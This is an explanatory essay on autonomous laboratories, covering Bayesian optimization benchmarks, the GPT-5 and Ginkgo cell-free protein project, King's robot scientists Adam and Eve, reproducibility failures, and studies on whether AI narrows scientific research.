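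Liang, Gongora and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking the Performance of Bayesian Optimization across Multiple Experimental Materials Science Domains*, tested similar searches on five datasets, and all of them beat random choice. The gain reached a factor of 16 on a set of 600 3D-printed structures, but only 2 to 5 on the other four datasets. They suspected the gain was smaller there because similar searches had already guided the data collection and mostly left out the poor regions, which made random choice look better. To check, they ran a search on the 600 structures and repeated the benchmark on only the ones it had visited, and the gain shrank considerably. The data that an autonomous laboratory leaves behind are a biased sample of what it could have tried, and anyone who later trains a model on them will be missing the same regions.

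The choice of surrogate model may look like a minor technical detail, but it partly determines where a search goes, even if nobody makes it for that reason. A Gaussian process that treated every variable as equally influential needed about 90 experiments to find most of the toughest structures. One that learned a separate sensitivity for each variable needed about 30, as did a random forest. These two faster searches started from the same two experiments and used the same acquisition function. Yet by the time both had found most of the toughest structures, only 60 to 65% of the structures tested by either search had been tested by both.

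A more recent review, *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025), found a median speed-up of 6 times across the literature, with larger gains when there are more variables. That is encouraging for ten-variable searches like the one in Liverpool. The median may be somewhat too high, since laboratories have little reason to publish searches that did worse than random choice. Random choice is also an odd baseline, as Rohr and colleagues acknowledge, because chemists rarely pick experiments that way.

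### How well chemists choose

Chemists may not be much harder to outperform. *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis* (Jia, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) studied a family of metal oxides that crystallize around organic molecules called amines. The main database of such crystals contained 5,010 of these structures, made with 415 amines. Of those amines, 70 (17%) appeared in 79% of the structures.

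In the team's tests, popular amines showed no sign of working better than unpopular ones, and they were not significantly cheaper. The team picked 27 popular amines and 28 that were rare or absent from the database, all sold by major suppliers. It drew about ten random recipes for each amine and ran 548 experiments. At least one recipe produced a good crystal for 17 of the 27 popular amines (63%) and for 21 of the 28 others (75%), a difference that could easily be chance.

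The same habit showed up in how chemists ran their reactions. The team had records of 557 reactions that three students had run over three years. Nearly all were at pH 8, the value in the published recipe. The random experiments succeeded over a much wider pH range.

These habits also affect software that learns from chemists' records. Jia and colleagues trained one model on 467 of the students' reactions and another on 370 random ones, then tested both on 110 new reactions. The model trained on random reactions was right 79% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on the students' reactions. The two models disagreed about 23 reactions. The model trained on the students' reactions predicted that all 23 would fail, but 16 succeeded.

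The comparison somewhat favours the random data, because the 110 test reactions also had random conditions. In a follow-up, the team ran reactions that only one of the two models had predicted would work. For the two amines where both models made such predictions, the model trained on the students' choices did slightly better, with 16 successes out of 20 against 12. But it made no such predictions for six other amines, and the model trained on random data made at least one correct one for each.

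People shaped the random experiments by choosing the 55 amines, ruling out physically impossible conditions and centring the draws on published recipes. Joshua Schrier and Alex Norquist, who worked on the study, later reflected on it in *Rolling the dice again*. They write that random choice is probably not the best way to generate data, only better than relying on people, and they describe chemists, themselves included, as creatures of habit.

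So software that keeps testing variations on its first success is doing what chemists already do, and a search space can be narrow before the software starts. A space built from those students' notebooks would have contained little besides pH 8, and no value of k would have moved the search outside that space.

### Language models as the chooser

A language model might help with this, because its training text covers far more ingredients than anyone would list. But it might rely on that text and ignore the laboratory's results. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) had AI agents choose experiments on genes and molecules. When they replaced the real results with randomly shuffled ones, the agents did just as well, which suggests that the agents had not been learning from the results. Conventional methods, including Gaussian processes, consistently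 outperformed the agents.

Newer findings are mixed. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) cites reports that language models optimize poorly unless developers train them further on data from the field. *La Agente Óptima* (2026), which describes a system where an AI agent and a Bayesian optimizer share a campaign, cites two studies in which such combinations beat conventional optimization alone. In one of those studies, however, a language model alone matched or beat the combination in some settings.

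### GPT-5 and the protein recipes

The largest well-documented test of a language model in this role is a 2026 collaboration between OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston biotechnology company. They connected OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, to Ginkgo's cloud laboratory, where customers run experiments remotely through software. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost* reports that the system tested more than 36,000 recipes. The preprint, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* by Smith, Wong and colleagues, gives the same figure for the whole project and 29,527 for the six main rounds.

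The aim was to make protein without living cells. The laboratory broke open bacteria and mixed the contents, called lysate, with DNA that encodes the protein, amino acids, salts and a source of energy. The test protein glowed green, so a machine could measure the yield from the brightness. The score was the cost of the ingredients per gram of protein.

People set that goal and chose the protein. They fixed the reaction volume, the amounts of lysate and DNA, a base mixture of salts and amino acids, the controls on each plate and the number of repeats. Ginkgo's staff wrote the instructions for the robots, and a checking program rejected designs the laboratory could not run. Within these limits, GPT-5 chose which other ingredients to add and how much of each, interpreted the results and wrote notes on what to try next. GPT-5's choices were mostly at the lowest level, but partly at the second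 because it also proposed explanations to test.

Unlike the Liverpool software, GPT-5 could ask for ingredients that were not on the list. It suggested so many in its notes that the team asked it to rank them, then bought the ones that were for sale and added them to later rounds. Several ended up in the best recipes. Some of its suggestions, including cheaper building blocks for RNA, matched ingredients that had been important to the best published recipe, which GPT-5 had not yet seen. People still decided what to buy, but GPT-5's suggestions expanded the search space.

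### Where the 40% saving came from

The best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, compared with $698 for the published benchmark, a saving of 40%. The preprint's figures allow a rough breakdown:

| | Published benchmark | Best recipe in the project |
|---|---|---|
| Lysate and DNA, per litre | $1,532 | $1,204 |
| Other ingredients, per litre | $144 | $79 |
| Total, per litre | $1,676 | $1,283 |
| Protein, per litre | 2.4 g | 3.04 g |
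| Cost per gram of protein | $698 | $422 |

Lysate and DNA account for most of the cost, and the project used less of both than the benchmark did. Lysate made up 25% of the reaction instead of 30%, and the DNA was little more than half as concentrated. But people had fixed those amounts. With everything else unchanged, including the yield, using less lysate and DNA would have lowered the cost to about $562 per gram, a reduction equal to half of the total saving. GPT-5 probably deserves some credit for this half too, because its recipes raised the yield when using less lysate could easily have lowered it.

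The higher yield is also hard to attribute. Performance jumped in the fourth round, just after people had changed the DNA design and improved how they prepared the lysate. In the same round, GPT-5 gained access to the internet, data analysis tools, more detailed results and the paper describing the benchmark. Smith and colleagues credit the combination, and the project's design makes it impossible to separate the causes. They did not report a comparison with recipes designed by a Bayesian optimizer or chosen at random, or one with shuffled results like the test by Gupta and colleagues. The project therefore shows that a system including GPT-5 can beat a published benchmark, but not how much of the gain came from GPT-5 learning from experiments.

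People and GPT-5 worked well together to make results more repeatable. In the first round, the yields of supposedly identical reactions often varied by more than 40%, and GPT-5 pointed this out in its notes. Staff then diluted some stock solutions so that the machines could dispense them more accurately, and changed others that were forming solids. The typical variation fell to 17%.

### Whether the gain carried over

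The robots ran the search in plates with 384 tiny wells, but the headline figures come from tests that staff ran by hand in small tubes, which probably let in more oxygen. The six best recipes all beat the benchmark's published cost and yield in the tubes, which is good evidence that the gain was not limited to the plates.

However, the recipes ranked differently in plates and in tubes. The cheapest recipe in tubes had the lowest yield of the six in the plates, at 0.29 grams per litre. The recipe with the highest plate yield, 0.78, was fifth cheapest in tubes. The plate measurements for some of these recipes varied widely, so the exact order means little. Still, among the top recipes, the plate result was a poor proxy for performance in tubes. The team reduced this problem by retesting a varied selection of promising recipes, not just the top few.

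They also tried one of the six recipes on twelve other proteins. It produced enough of six proteins to see with a standard laboratory test, and a second type of test detected nine. Smith and colleagues conclude that particular proteins may need further optimization. They don't report costs for the twelve proteins or compare the results with the benchmark recipe, so they show the 40% saving only for the green protein.

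The evidence for GPT-5's explanations of why the recipes worked is weaker than the evidence that they worked. For example, in the last round, recipes containing an inexpensive compound called spermidine had a median yield of 0.253 grams per litre, compared with 0.131 for recipes without it. But GPT-5 chose which recipes contained spermidine. If it mostly added the compound to recipes that were already promising, the gap would overstate the effect. Smith and colleagues call such explanations plausible but say they need further experiments. Rohr and colleagues had found a similar problem with their catalysts, where searches that concentrated on good results produced worse data for understanding the rest.

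It is also harder to tell whether GPT-5 explored enough. With m + k·s, anyone can look up k and work out why the software passed over a candidate. GPT-5 has no such setting, and its written reasons may not fully explain its choices. In the first three rounds, the team asked another language model to act as a senior scientist and score each design. Some of the best recipes came from designs with high scores and some from designs with low ones, and costs kept falling when the team stopped scoring altogether. In the last round, the team tried to encourage variety by selecting designs according to how well GPT-5's reasoning met criteria written by human experts.

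## Robot scientists that choose hypotheses, and whether results repeat

The Liverpool robot and GPT-5 both looked for mixtures that scored well. Some autonomous laboratories instead try to find out which of several explanations is true, so a low reading can be as useful as a high one. The best-documented examples are the robot scientists that Ross King and colleagues have built since the early 2000s. People pick the topic and the software picks the hypotheses and experiments, so these robots work at the second level of choice.

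When a laboratory's software rejects hypotheses based on its measurements, those measurements need to be right. If a result would not repeat, the software may have rejected the correct hypothesis.

### Choosing the test that rules out the most for the money

*Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (King, Whelan and colleagues, 2004) describes the first of these systems, which studied how baker's yeast makes three amino acids it needs to grow. Yeast builds them through a chain of chemical reactions. Each reaction depends on an enzyme, and genes carry the instructions for the enzymes. Deleting one of those genes breaks the chain and the yeast stops growing, but it recovers if it is fed a compound that comes after the break.

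Craven's 2009 lecture *Refining Metabolic Network Models in the Robot Scientist Project* gives an example. Yeast without the gene YPR060C does not grow on a basic medium. Adding the compound chorismate does not restore growth, but adding prephenate, the next compound in the metabolic pathway, does. The gene must therefore be needed to convert chorismate to prephenate.

The system's software contained a map of the reactions but not which gene belonged to which step. It proposed pairings of genes and steps that would explain the results so far. For each pairing, it used the map to predict whether the yeast would grow in every test the robot could run. It then chose the next test by estimating

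expected cost = price of this test + (average price of the other tests × expected number of tests still needed)

The number of tests still needed depends on how evenly a test divides the remaining hypotheses. A test with two possible outcomes can at best halve the list, so eight equally likely hypotheses take three tests and four take two. Suppose eight hypotheses remain and the other tests cost £50 on average:

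| Test | Price | How it divides the eight | Expected cost of later tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £10 | 1 and 7 | 7/8 × 3 × £50 ≈ £131 | £141 |
| B | £30 | 4 and 4 | 2 × £50 = £100 | £130 |
| C | £200 | 4 and 4 | 2 × £50 = £100 | £300 |

The software runs test B. Test A is cheaper but will probably leave seven hypotheses possible, and C rules out no more than B. Prices mattered a lot in practice, because the most expensive compound the robot could add cost more than 900 times as much as the cheapest.

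Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments* describes the trial, which covered eight genes whose roles biologists already knew and nine compounds that the robot could add singly or in pairs. Running all 360 possible tests, 45 per gene, would have taken more than 180 days. The team allowed five rounds, or ten days. Reaching the same accuracy cost three times as much by always running the cheapest test as by following the software's rule, and 100 times as much by picking tests at random. In early trials, the best of nine graduate scientists needed about as many rounds as the robot.

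This rule chooses experiments that separate hypotheses and does not reward growth. It therefore avoids the bias of the acquisition function in the previous section, m + k·s, which favours experiments that are likely to succeed. Searches that used that function learned little about poor candidates. However, the rule can only separate hypotheses that the available tests can tell apart. For five of the eight genes, tests with the nine compounds could not narrow the answer to a single enzyme, whichever experiments the software chose.

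### What Adam found

In the Robohub interview *What I've learned from 25 years of automated science* (2026), King says the 2004 system did not automate the whole cycle and discovered nothing new. Technicians still moved the trays of yeast in and out of the incubators. The system's successor, Adam, could start about a thousand growth experiments a day and needed people mainly to restock it and remove waste, although its builders advised keeping a technician nearby.

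Adam looked for the genes behind "orphan" enzymes, which yeast is thought to have although nobody has identified the gene responsible. Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010), in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, explain how it worked:

1. The software searched its map of yeast metabolism for reactions with no known gene.
2. It looked up genes that produce the same enzyme in other organisms.
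3. It searched the yeast genome for similar genes, and each match became a hypothesis.
4. It worked out which added compounds should change the growth of yeast lacking that gene.
5. The robot grew that yeast and ordinary yeast, with and without each compound, several times over.
6. Statistical software judged whether the difference in growth fitted the hypothesis.

The price-based rule is documented for the earlier machine. In this study, Adam tested all 20 hypotheses, which concerned 13 enzymes, and followed a standard plan for each.

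| Result | Number of hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Supported, with no earlier evidence | 12 |
| Supported, but published evidence already existed | 5 |
| Supported, but another explanation fits the results | 1 |
| Not supported | 2 |

The team checked three of the hypotheses by hand, purifying the protein each gene produces and testing whether it catalyzed the predicted reaction. All three did. One of the three already had published support, so direct tests confirmed two of the twelve new findings. The other ten were supported only by growth curves, which are indirect evidence.

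The team also searched the literature and found strong evidence for six of the 20 hypotheses. Adam had wrongly treated the enzymes in those six as orphans because its database was incomplete, much as gaps in databases made known materials look new to the A-Lab. The error was useful because it gave the team six hypotheses with known answers. Adam's experiments supported five of them and missed one.

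### What Adam's model left out

Adam's one apparent false positive was its prediction that the gene YIL033C encodes glutaminase, an enzyme that breaks down the amino acid glutamine. The robot's tests with 11 compounds agreed with the prediction. But biologists already knew that this gene helps to control a kinase, a type of enzyme that switches other proteins on and off. Disturbing that control could also change how yeast grows on the same compounds. Adam's map of metabolism did not include control by kinases, so this explanation was not among its hypotheses. Sparkes and colleagues add that the gene might do both jobs.

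The error was not apparent from the statistics. The glutaminase result was among the strongest of the 20, and the chance of getting it from randomly labelled data was below one in 10,000. As with the A-Lab, repeating the experiment would probably have produced the same result and led to the same mistaken conclusion.

The omission helped Adam work. *The Use of AI-Robotic Systems for Scientific Discovery* (Gower, Korovin and colleagues, 2024) reports that Adam's builders left many known facts out of its theory so that the software would propose only hypotheses its equipment could test. People therefore decided in advance which explanations the system could consider, and it took a person who knew about the missing explanations to find the mistake.

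### From Eve to the 2026 system

Eve, which the same group commissioned in 2009, was built for drug discovery. It was meant to screen a library of 14,400 compounds until it had enough promising ones, retest those several times at different concentrations, and then use their chemical structures to predict what to try next. King says in the Robohub interview that Eve optimizes a process "rather than doing pure science", and that most autonomous laboratories do the same.

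On 30 September 2026, Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden announced that its researchers had updated Eve with language models and automated reasoning and returned it to yeast biology (Wik, 2026, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*). The announcement is based on a June 2026 paper, *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026).

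The hypotheses came from inductive logic programming and a statistical model, not from the language models. Inductive logic programming, an older technique, searched about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast for rules that describe groups of strains, such as those that tolerate lithium poorly. The statistical model then linked these rules to amino acid levels measured in thousands of strains, each missing one gene. It found, for example, that lithium-sensitive strains tend to contain less arginine, which suggests that feeding yeast arginine might help it survive lithium.

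The researchers limited the database to traits their equipment could measure or change. The logic program then produced 735 rules, and 390 of them matched distinct sets of strains. Linking these to amino acids gave 1,933 hypotheses. The software dropped amino acids whose levels it could not predict, and ranked the remaining hypotheses by the strength of the statistical link.

Agents running on GPT-4o, a 2024 language model from OpenAI, then planned the experiments. One agent wrote several plans for each hypothesis, another picked the best, and a third turned it into instructions for the robots. The software checked these instructions against the original hypothesis. Each plan included a negative control, an amino acid that should not have the predicted effect. If the control changes growth as much as the amino acid in the hypothesis does, the effect probably has little to do with that amino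 acid.

The team assessed nine hypotheses. Seven came from the ranked list, an eighth came from analysing the results of one of those seven, and the team judged the ninth from data it already had.

| Hypothesis tested | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Arginine makes caffeine more harmful | Upheld |
| Aminoadipate protects against formic acid | Upheld, though both substances are highly toxic on their own |
| Glutamate makes spermine more harmful | Partly upheld: growth fell, but glutamate did not build up in the cells |
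| Glutamate makes formic acid more harmful | Not upheld: it protected the cells, and the control protected them far more |
| Lysine makes very sugary conditions more harmful | Not upheld: it protected the cells |
| Glutamine changes resistance to acetic acid | Not upheld: the control had an equally strong effect |
| Arginine protects against lithium | Not upheld |
| Proline protects against lactic acid | Not upheld |
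| Proline makes formic acid more harmful | Not upheld, judging by stored data |

The experiments upheld two of the nine hypotheses tested and partly upheld another. When adding the amino acid had a clear effect, the effect was in the predicted direction only about half the time. Nine tests are too few to estimate a success rate for the other hypotheses, but the results are a reason not to treat a list of 1,933 hypotheses as likely discoveries. The failures were still informative. Nobody had predicted that lysine would protect yeast from high sugar, and the result for glutamate and formic acid led to the aminoadipate experiment.

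People defined the scope of the research and decided which compounds to stock. The stock affected the choice of hypotheses, because the software selected aminoadipate as the highest-ranked compound available in the laboratory. People also reviewed every plan for safety, prepared solutions, moved some plates and carried data between machines that were not networked. Brunnsåker and colleagues say the system needs no other intellectual input from people. In the announcement, King says human scientists remain essential for "defining research priorities".

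### Repeatable, reproducible and robust

Eve also checked published results. Roper, Abdel-Rehim and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the reproducibility and robustness of the cancer biology literature by robot*, use King's distinction between *repeatable* results, which hold in the same laboratory, and *reproducible* ones, which also hold in other laboratories. They add a third term, *robust*, for results that hold under a wide range of conditions.

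Roper and colleagues used software to search 12,260 papers for statements that a drug changes the activity of a gene in breast cancer, and chose 74 of high medical interest. Two teams then used Eve to test these 74 in two breast cancer cell lines. They found statistically significant evidence of repeatability for 43 statements (58%), but evidence of reproducibility or robustness for only 22 (30%).

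Some of the 70% of claims that did not hold up may still be true, because a real effect may be too small for a particular experiment to detect, or may occur only in other cells or at other doses. But both teams used the same robot, which is an easier test than starting again in a laboratory with different equipment. The gap between 43 and 22 suggests that repeating an experiment in the same way is a poor substitute for varying the conditions.

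Autonomous laboratories usually do the easier kind of check, which is whether a result repeats within one experiment. The Chalmers system tested each hypothesis on its own plate, with about ten samples per condition. Those samples share a batch of growth medium, an incubator and a measuring instrument. If they agree, the result does not depend on one badly filled well, but a fault could still have affected the whole plate. AI agents looking for better ways to train models have a similar problem when a method works in their own test setting but fails in another.

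### Why results fail to repeat

Robots should be good at repeating experiments because they measure out liquids more consistently than people do and can log every step, but the laboratory around them changes. In *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter*, a survey of autonomous laboratories that study materials such as gels and polymers, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) list drifting instruments, aging chemicals and varying room conditions. They conclude that autonomous laboratories fail more often because the loop of choosing and running experiments becomes unreliable in physical conditions than because the search method is slightly inferior.

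Drift is particularly troublesome when software chooses the experiments, because the software's choices also change over time. Suppose a sensor's lamp loses 2% of its brightness a day, and the software tests low temperatures on Monday and high temperatures on Saturday. Even if temperature has no effect, Saturday's readings will be about 10% lower, and the model will wrongly show that heat is harmful. If the software had tested the temperatures in random order, the drift would have looked like noise.

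A common remedy is to measure an unchanging reference sample at regular intervals. Brunnsåker and colleagues did this with their chemical measurements and also randomized the order in which they ran the samples. Randomizing is not always practical for a robot. Gower and colleagues note that some liquid-handling machines cannot carry out certain balanced arrangements of samples, and others take orders of magnitude longer to do it.

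Logs help only with conditions that someone decided to record. Whoever programs the robot has to specify which conditions stay constant and which don't matter, and any of these choices can be wrong. Sparkes and colleagues acknowledged that people notice flawed plastic containers, faulty instruments and misplaced plates more easily than robots do. A technician can see that a well is cloudy and look into it, but software that receives only one number per well may miss the problem.

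### What went wrong at Argonne

*Navigating the path to autonomy* (Robertson, Shkrob and colleagues, 2026) is unusually frank about such problems. The team, at Argonne National Laboratory, wanted to find liquids in which the charged molecules used in one type of battery remain stable. Air destroys many of these molecules, and the best liquids take the longest to test because the molecules break down so slowly in them.

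The team tried four ways of measuring how fast the molecules decay. The most trustworthy one took four months to test 15 combinations. Another produced signals so complicated that people had to keep interpreting them. In a third, the sampling needle punctured the seals and let air in. The team finally settled on plates with hundreds of small wells and an instrument that measures the colour of each, since the solutions fade as the charged molecules decay. That allowed 768 samples a week, but it caused new problems:

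| Problem | Effect | What the team did |
|---|---|---|
| Air passed through the film that sealed the plate | Solutions faded from the top down | Moved the instrument into a sealed box of nitrogen |
| Some liquids dissolved the plastic plates | Wells turned cloudy or black | Tested other plastics, then bought costly glass-coated plates |
| Dew formed under the seal | Colour readings shifted unpredictably | Shook the plates, changed the shape of the wells and corrected the data |
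| The robot was slightly out of line with the narrow wells | It picked up the whole plate while collecting liquid | Stressed the need for alignment and safety checks |

The air leak is the most instructive of these. A solution that fades because air got in looks much like one that fades because the liquid is unsuitable. Robertson and colleagues noticed the leak when control samples in a familiar solvent faded in layers. Without those controls, the software could have learned to rate good liquids as bad, and the error would have been worst for the most stable ones, which spend the longest under the film.

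Even with these problems under control, the software was only two to three times as fast as a well-designed set of random trials, while the median speedup in the literature is six times. Its advantage shrank as it used up the promising chemicals. Buying and preparing about 150 chemicals became the main limit on speed. The team stopped while still finding occasional good candidates, because each new one took too much effort. Robertson and colleagues write that the digital part of such a laboratory is "often the easiest part".

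Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues (2024), in *Delocalized, asynchronous, closed-loop discovery of organic laser emitters*, used shared planning software to connect five laboratories around the world in a search for materials for organic lasers, which use carbon-based molecules to amplify light. The laboratories divided the work of making and measuring the molecules, and found 21 new materials that matched or beat the best known. The team then made a larger batch of a leading material and confirmed its light emission in a thin film, the form a device would use.

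The five laboratories divided the work rather than repeating it, so their participation doesn't amount to five confirmations. But the material had to be made in one place and measured in another, so the result can't depend entirely on the peculiarities of one laboratory. The thin-film test also put the material in conditions closer to its intended use. The comparison with Argonne is uneven because the Argonne molecules had to be kept away from air for days or weeks, but it suggests that how well a loop works depends at least as much on the materials it handles as on the software that runs it.

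### Three kinds of failed experiment

A poor experimental result has three possible explanations. It may be a *true negative*, where the laboratory ran the experiment as intended and the idea was wrong. It may come from a *bad measurement* of a good sample, or from a *mechanical failure* that prevented the intended sample from being made. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI for Science in Space* that a pump can carry out its command without the delivered volume being known. A log entry reading "completed" therefore does not rule out mechanical failure.

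Many loops need a single number for each experiment, and it is tempting to enter zero whenever something goes wrong. The software then learns something different in each case:

| What happened | What the software learns from a low score | A better response |
|---|---|---|
| True negative | Correctly, that this option is poor | Keep the result |
| Bad measurement | Wrongly, that a possibly good option is poor | Measure again, alongside a reference sample |
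| Mechanical failure | A false fact about a sample that nobody made | Record the cause, then repair the fault or mark the option as beyond the equipment |

A false low reading can do lasting damage. In the previous section's example, the model predicted 7 for candidate B with an uncertainty of 3, so B scored 13 with k = 2 and the laboratory tested it. Its true value was 12. Suppose a blocked pipette leaves the well empty and the software records 0. The model might now predict 0.5 for B with an uncertainty of 0.5, which gives a score of 1.5. Its predictions for similar mixtures fall too. The laboratory is unlikely to test B again, so the error will probably remain. False high readings tend to be discovered sooner, because the software keeps testing similar mixtures. The A-Lab had the opposite problem, because it stopped working on a target once its software had misread a scan as a success.

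Mechanical failures are worse when they follow a pattern. Thick liquids are hard to pipette, and the Argonne team had to change its robot's flow rates by a factor of ten to handle some of them. If a laboratory scores every failed transfer as zero, its model will learn that thick liquids perform badly, and the search will narrow because of the robot's trouble pipetting them rather than their chemistry.

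Leaving failed runs out of the data avoids this, but then the model's prediction for the failed mixture doesn't change, so the software may keep proposing the same impossible experiment. Chen, Wang and their co-authors recommend logging failures with their causes, so that the software can learn separately what works well and what the equipment can do.

A robot scientist that eliminates hypotheses is even more vulnerable to wrong readings, because a single one can permanently remove the right answer. In the YPR060C example, if the robot fails to add the prephenate, the yeast will not grow and the software will reject the correct step. King, Young and colleagues (2005) report in *The Robot Scientist Project* that the first machine had about 25% noise when judging growth, mostly from contamination. If a quarter of readings were wrong, software that accepted every reading would get through five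 without an error only 24% of the time (0.75⁵).

Lowering the probability of a hypothesis is safer than deleting it. With two equally likely hypotheses and a test that is right three times out of four, one reading makes the favoured hypothesis 75% likely. A second reading that agrees raises this to 90%, and a third to 96%. But the calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If contamination has spread across a plate, every well may give the same wrong result, and the software will keep raising the probability even though the extra readings add no information.

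Controls can separate the three kinds of failure more reliably than repetition alone. Adam grew ordinary yeast alongside each altered strain, and if the ordinary yeast also fails to grow, the problem is probably the plate, not the missing gene. The Chalmers system also measured whether the added amino acid had built up inside the cells. It had not built up in three of the experiments, including the one in which glutamate protected yeast from formic acid. Those experiments show the effect of adding the amino acid to the medium, but they barely test the original hypothesis, which was about the amount inside the cell. If the software had recorded only growth, it would have counted the formic acid result as plain evidence against the hypothesis.

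Someone still has to decide which results count as failures, and that decision can also bias the research. A person or an AI agent who looks for faults only after an unwelcome result will discard mostly unwelcome results. The Chalmers software instead used a fixed rule to exclude any well whose growth curve was too far from the typical one, and it reported each exclusion. Such a rule can discard a real surprise, but it applies equally whether or not a result supports a hypothesis, and other people can check the list of exclusions.

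## Whether AI narrows what science studies

In a single laboratory, one badly set parameter in the acquisition function can narrow the search. Across a scientific field, thousands of researchers choose their own topics, but if a new tool makes some topics much easier than others, the field may still drift towards the easier ones without anyone deciding that it should.

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* that AI is narrowing what science studies. *Nature* published the final version in January 2026. The study is evidence of how people's research agendas change when AI makes certain kinds of work easier. It doesn't test AI systems that set agendas, because people chose all the topics.

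### How the study measured narrowing

The team analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They left out computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop AI itself. To find the papers that used AI, they trained the language model BERT on titles and abstracts. They first used examples from eight AI journals and conferences, then retrained the model on a larger set of AI publications that the first version had identified.

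BERT flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total. Experts labelled 1,320 papers independently, and BERT scored 0.875 out of 1 against their labels on a measure that penalises both missed papers and false alarms. The definition of AI was broad, covering large language models and older statistical techniques such as principal component analysis.

The team then measured how widely each group of papers spread, which they call *knowledge extent*:

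1. A second language model turns each paper into 768 numbers, which work like coordinates on a map. Papers on similar subjects end up close together.
2. The team draws 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers at random from one discipline.
3. For each group, they find the average position, which is the centre.
4. The distance from the centre to the farthest paper is the group's knowledge extent.
5. They repeat the draw 1,000 times and compare the medians.

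The AI papers had a knowledge extent 4.63% smaller than the others. The gap appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 sub-fields. Knowledge extent measures distance, so the gap does not mean that 4.63% of topics have disappeared. The measure depends on the single farthest paper in each sample, which makes it sensitive to outliers, but a second measure of how evenly the papers were spread showed a difference in the same direction.

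The other main results compare AI papers, or the scientists who wrote them, with the rest:

| Measure | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per scientist per year | 3.02 times as many | – |
| Citations per scientist per year | 4.84 times as many | – |
| Expected time until a junior scientist leads a project | 7.33 years | 8.70 years |
| Junior scientists per team | 1.99 | 2.89 |
| Established scientists per team | 3.58 | 4.01 |
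| Engagement among follow-on papers | 22% less | – |

Engagement here means how often papers that cite the same earlier work also cite each other. If 20 papers cite one original, they form 190 pairs, of which perhaps 19 are linked by a citation. With 22% less engagement, about 15 would be linked. Hao and colleagues read the lower engagement as a sign that AI papers attract crowds of researchers who don't build on one another's work. Across the whole literature, papers that shared a source but did not cite each other were usually further apart in subject than papers that did, yet the closest unlinked pairs were much closer than any linked pair. Some of the teams behind those closest pairs were probably doing nearly the same work without knowing it.

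### Is data the reason?

The team suspects a feedback loop in which popular problems lead people to build large datasets, the datasets make AI useful, and the resulting successes draw more scientists to the same problems. Zhao (2026) describes this loop in a news report for Science, *AI has supercharged scientists—but may have shrunk science*.

Hao and colleagues tested this against three other explanations. The first two were that scientists might use AI more on topics that were already influential or that funders favoured. Neither factor's correlation with AI use reached 0.1, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The third was that AI papers might form a closed cluster of topics that suit the technology. The team rejected this because papers that did not use AI cited AI papers more often than other AI papers did. This is weak evidence if it rests on raw counts, since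 more than 99% of the papers that could cite AI papers did not use AI.

The correlation between data abundance and AI use rose from 0.24 in the period up to 2014 to 0.36 from 2015 to 2022 and 0.43 since. Squaring these figures shows that data abundance could account for 6%, 13% and 18% of the variation in AI use between topics. The true share could be higher, because the team measured data abundance only roughly, by how often words such as "data" and "dataset" appeared in a topic's titles and abstracts.

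But the attraction of data-rich topics doesn't seem to fully explain the narrowing. When the team sorted topics into ten tiers by how much data was available and compared papers within each tier, the AI papers still covered a narrower range.

### Other ways to read the numbers

One possible reason is that any group of papers defined by a shared method will look narrower than everything else. Papers that use electron microscopes probably cover less ground than papers that don't, but that wouldn't show that microscopes narrow science. AI papers also share vocabulary, which may place them closer together on the map whatever they are about. A comparison with another technique would help settle this, but the team compared AI with nanotechnology only on citations, not on the spread of topics.

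The figures for individual scientists have a similar weakness, because ambitious or well-funded people may be quicker to adopt AI. A fairer comparison in the study matched scientists who started using AI in their third year with others who had similar records up to then but never used it. By the tenth year, the AI users published 9.61% more papers a year and received 24.45% more citations. That advantage is useful but far smaller than the raw threefold gap in papers, so most of the raw gap probably reflects who adopts AI.

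Two of the study's findings also complicate the claim that science is narrowing. Papers that cite an AI paper spread 3.46% wider around it than papers that cite other work, perhaps because AI papers supply tools that many fields can use. And sub-fields that covered more ground did not have noticeably more citations or more disruptive papers. The team takes this to mean that variety does no harm, but the study also found no evidence that it helps.

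Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish causation. Most of their data also predates language models. Results for papers published since 2023 are in the same direction but weaker.

### What later studies found

*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) examined more than 227 million works in 46 fields, using a language model to separate papers that used AI as a method from papers that only discussed it. The AI-based work was again concentrated on fewer topics, which makes it less likely that Hao and colleagues got their result by mislabelling papers. But both teams compared papers that use AI with papers that don't, so the objection about shared methods applies to both.

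In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, published in November 2026, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues examined whether science as a whole had changed. They measured how much the wording of randomly paired papers differed, using 2.5 million full texts from 2015 to 2025. Variety in wording stayed flat in physics and mathematics. In computer science it fell steadily throughout, slightly more slowly after 2021. It seemed to drop in the health and life sciences after 2022, but most of the drop vanished once the team removed 105 stock phrases about licences, disclosures and authors' roles.

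These results are compatible with those of Hao and colleagues, because if fewer than 1% of papers cover 5% less ground, the average over all papers will barely change. But the results count against the stronger claim that AI has already narrowed science as a whole.

Whether AI has narrowed medical research is still in dispute. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, found that the range of topics in medicine grew after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and then contracted. James Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, helped to lead both this study and the one in Nature, so the two are not fully independent. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate ChatGPT's effect from the effects of other changes in medicine at the time, such as the end of the pandemic.

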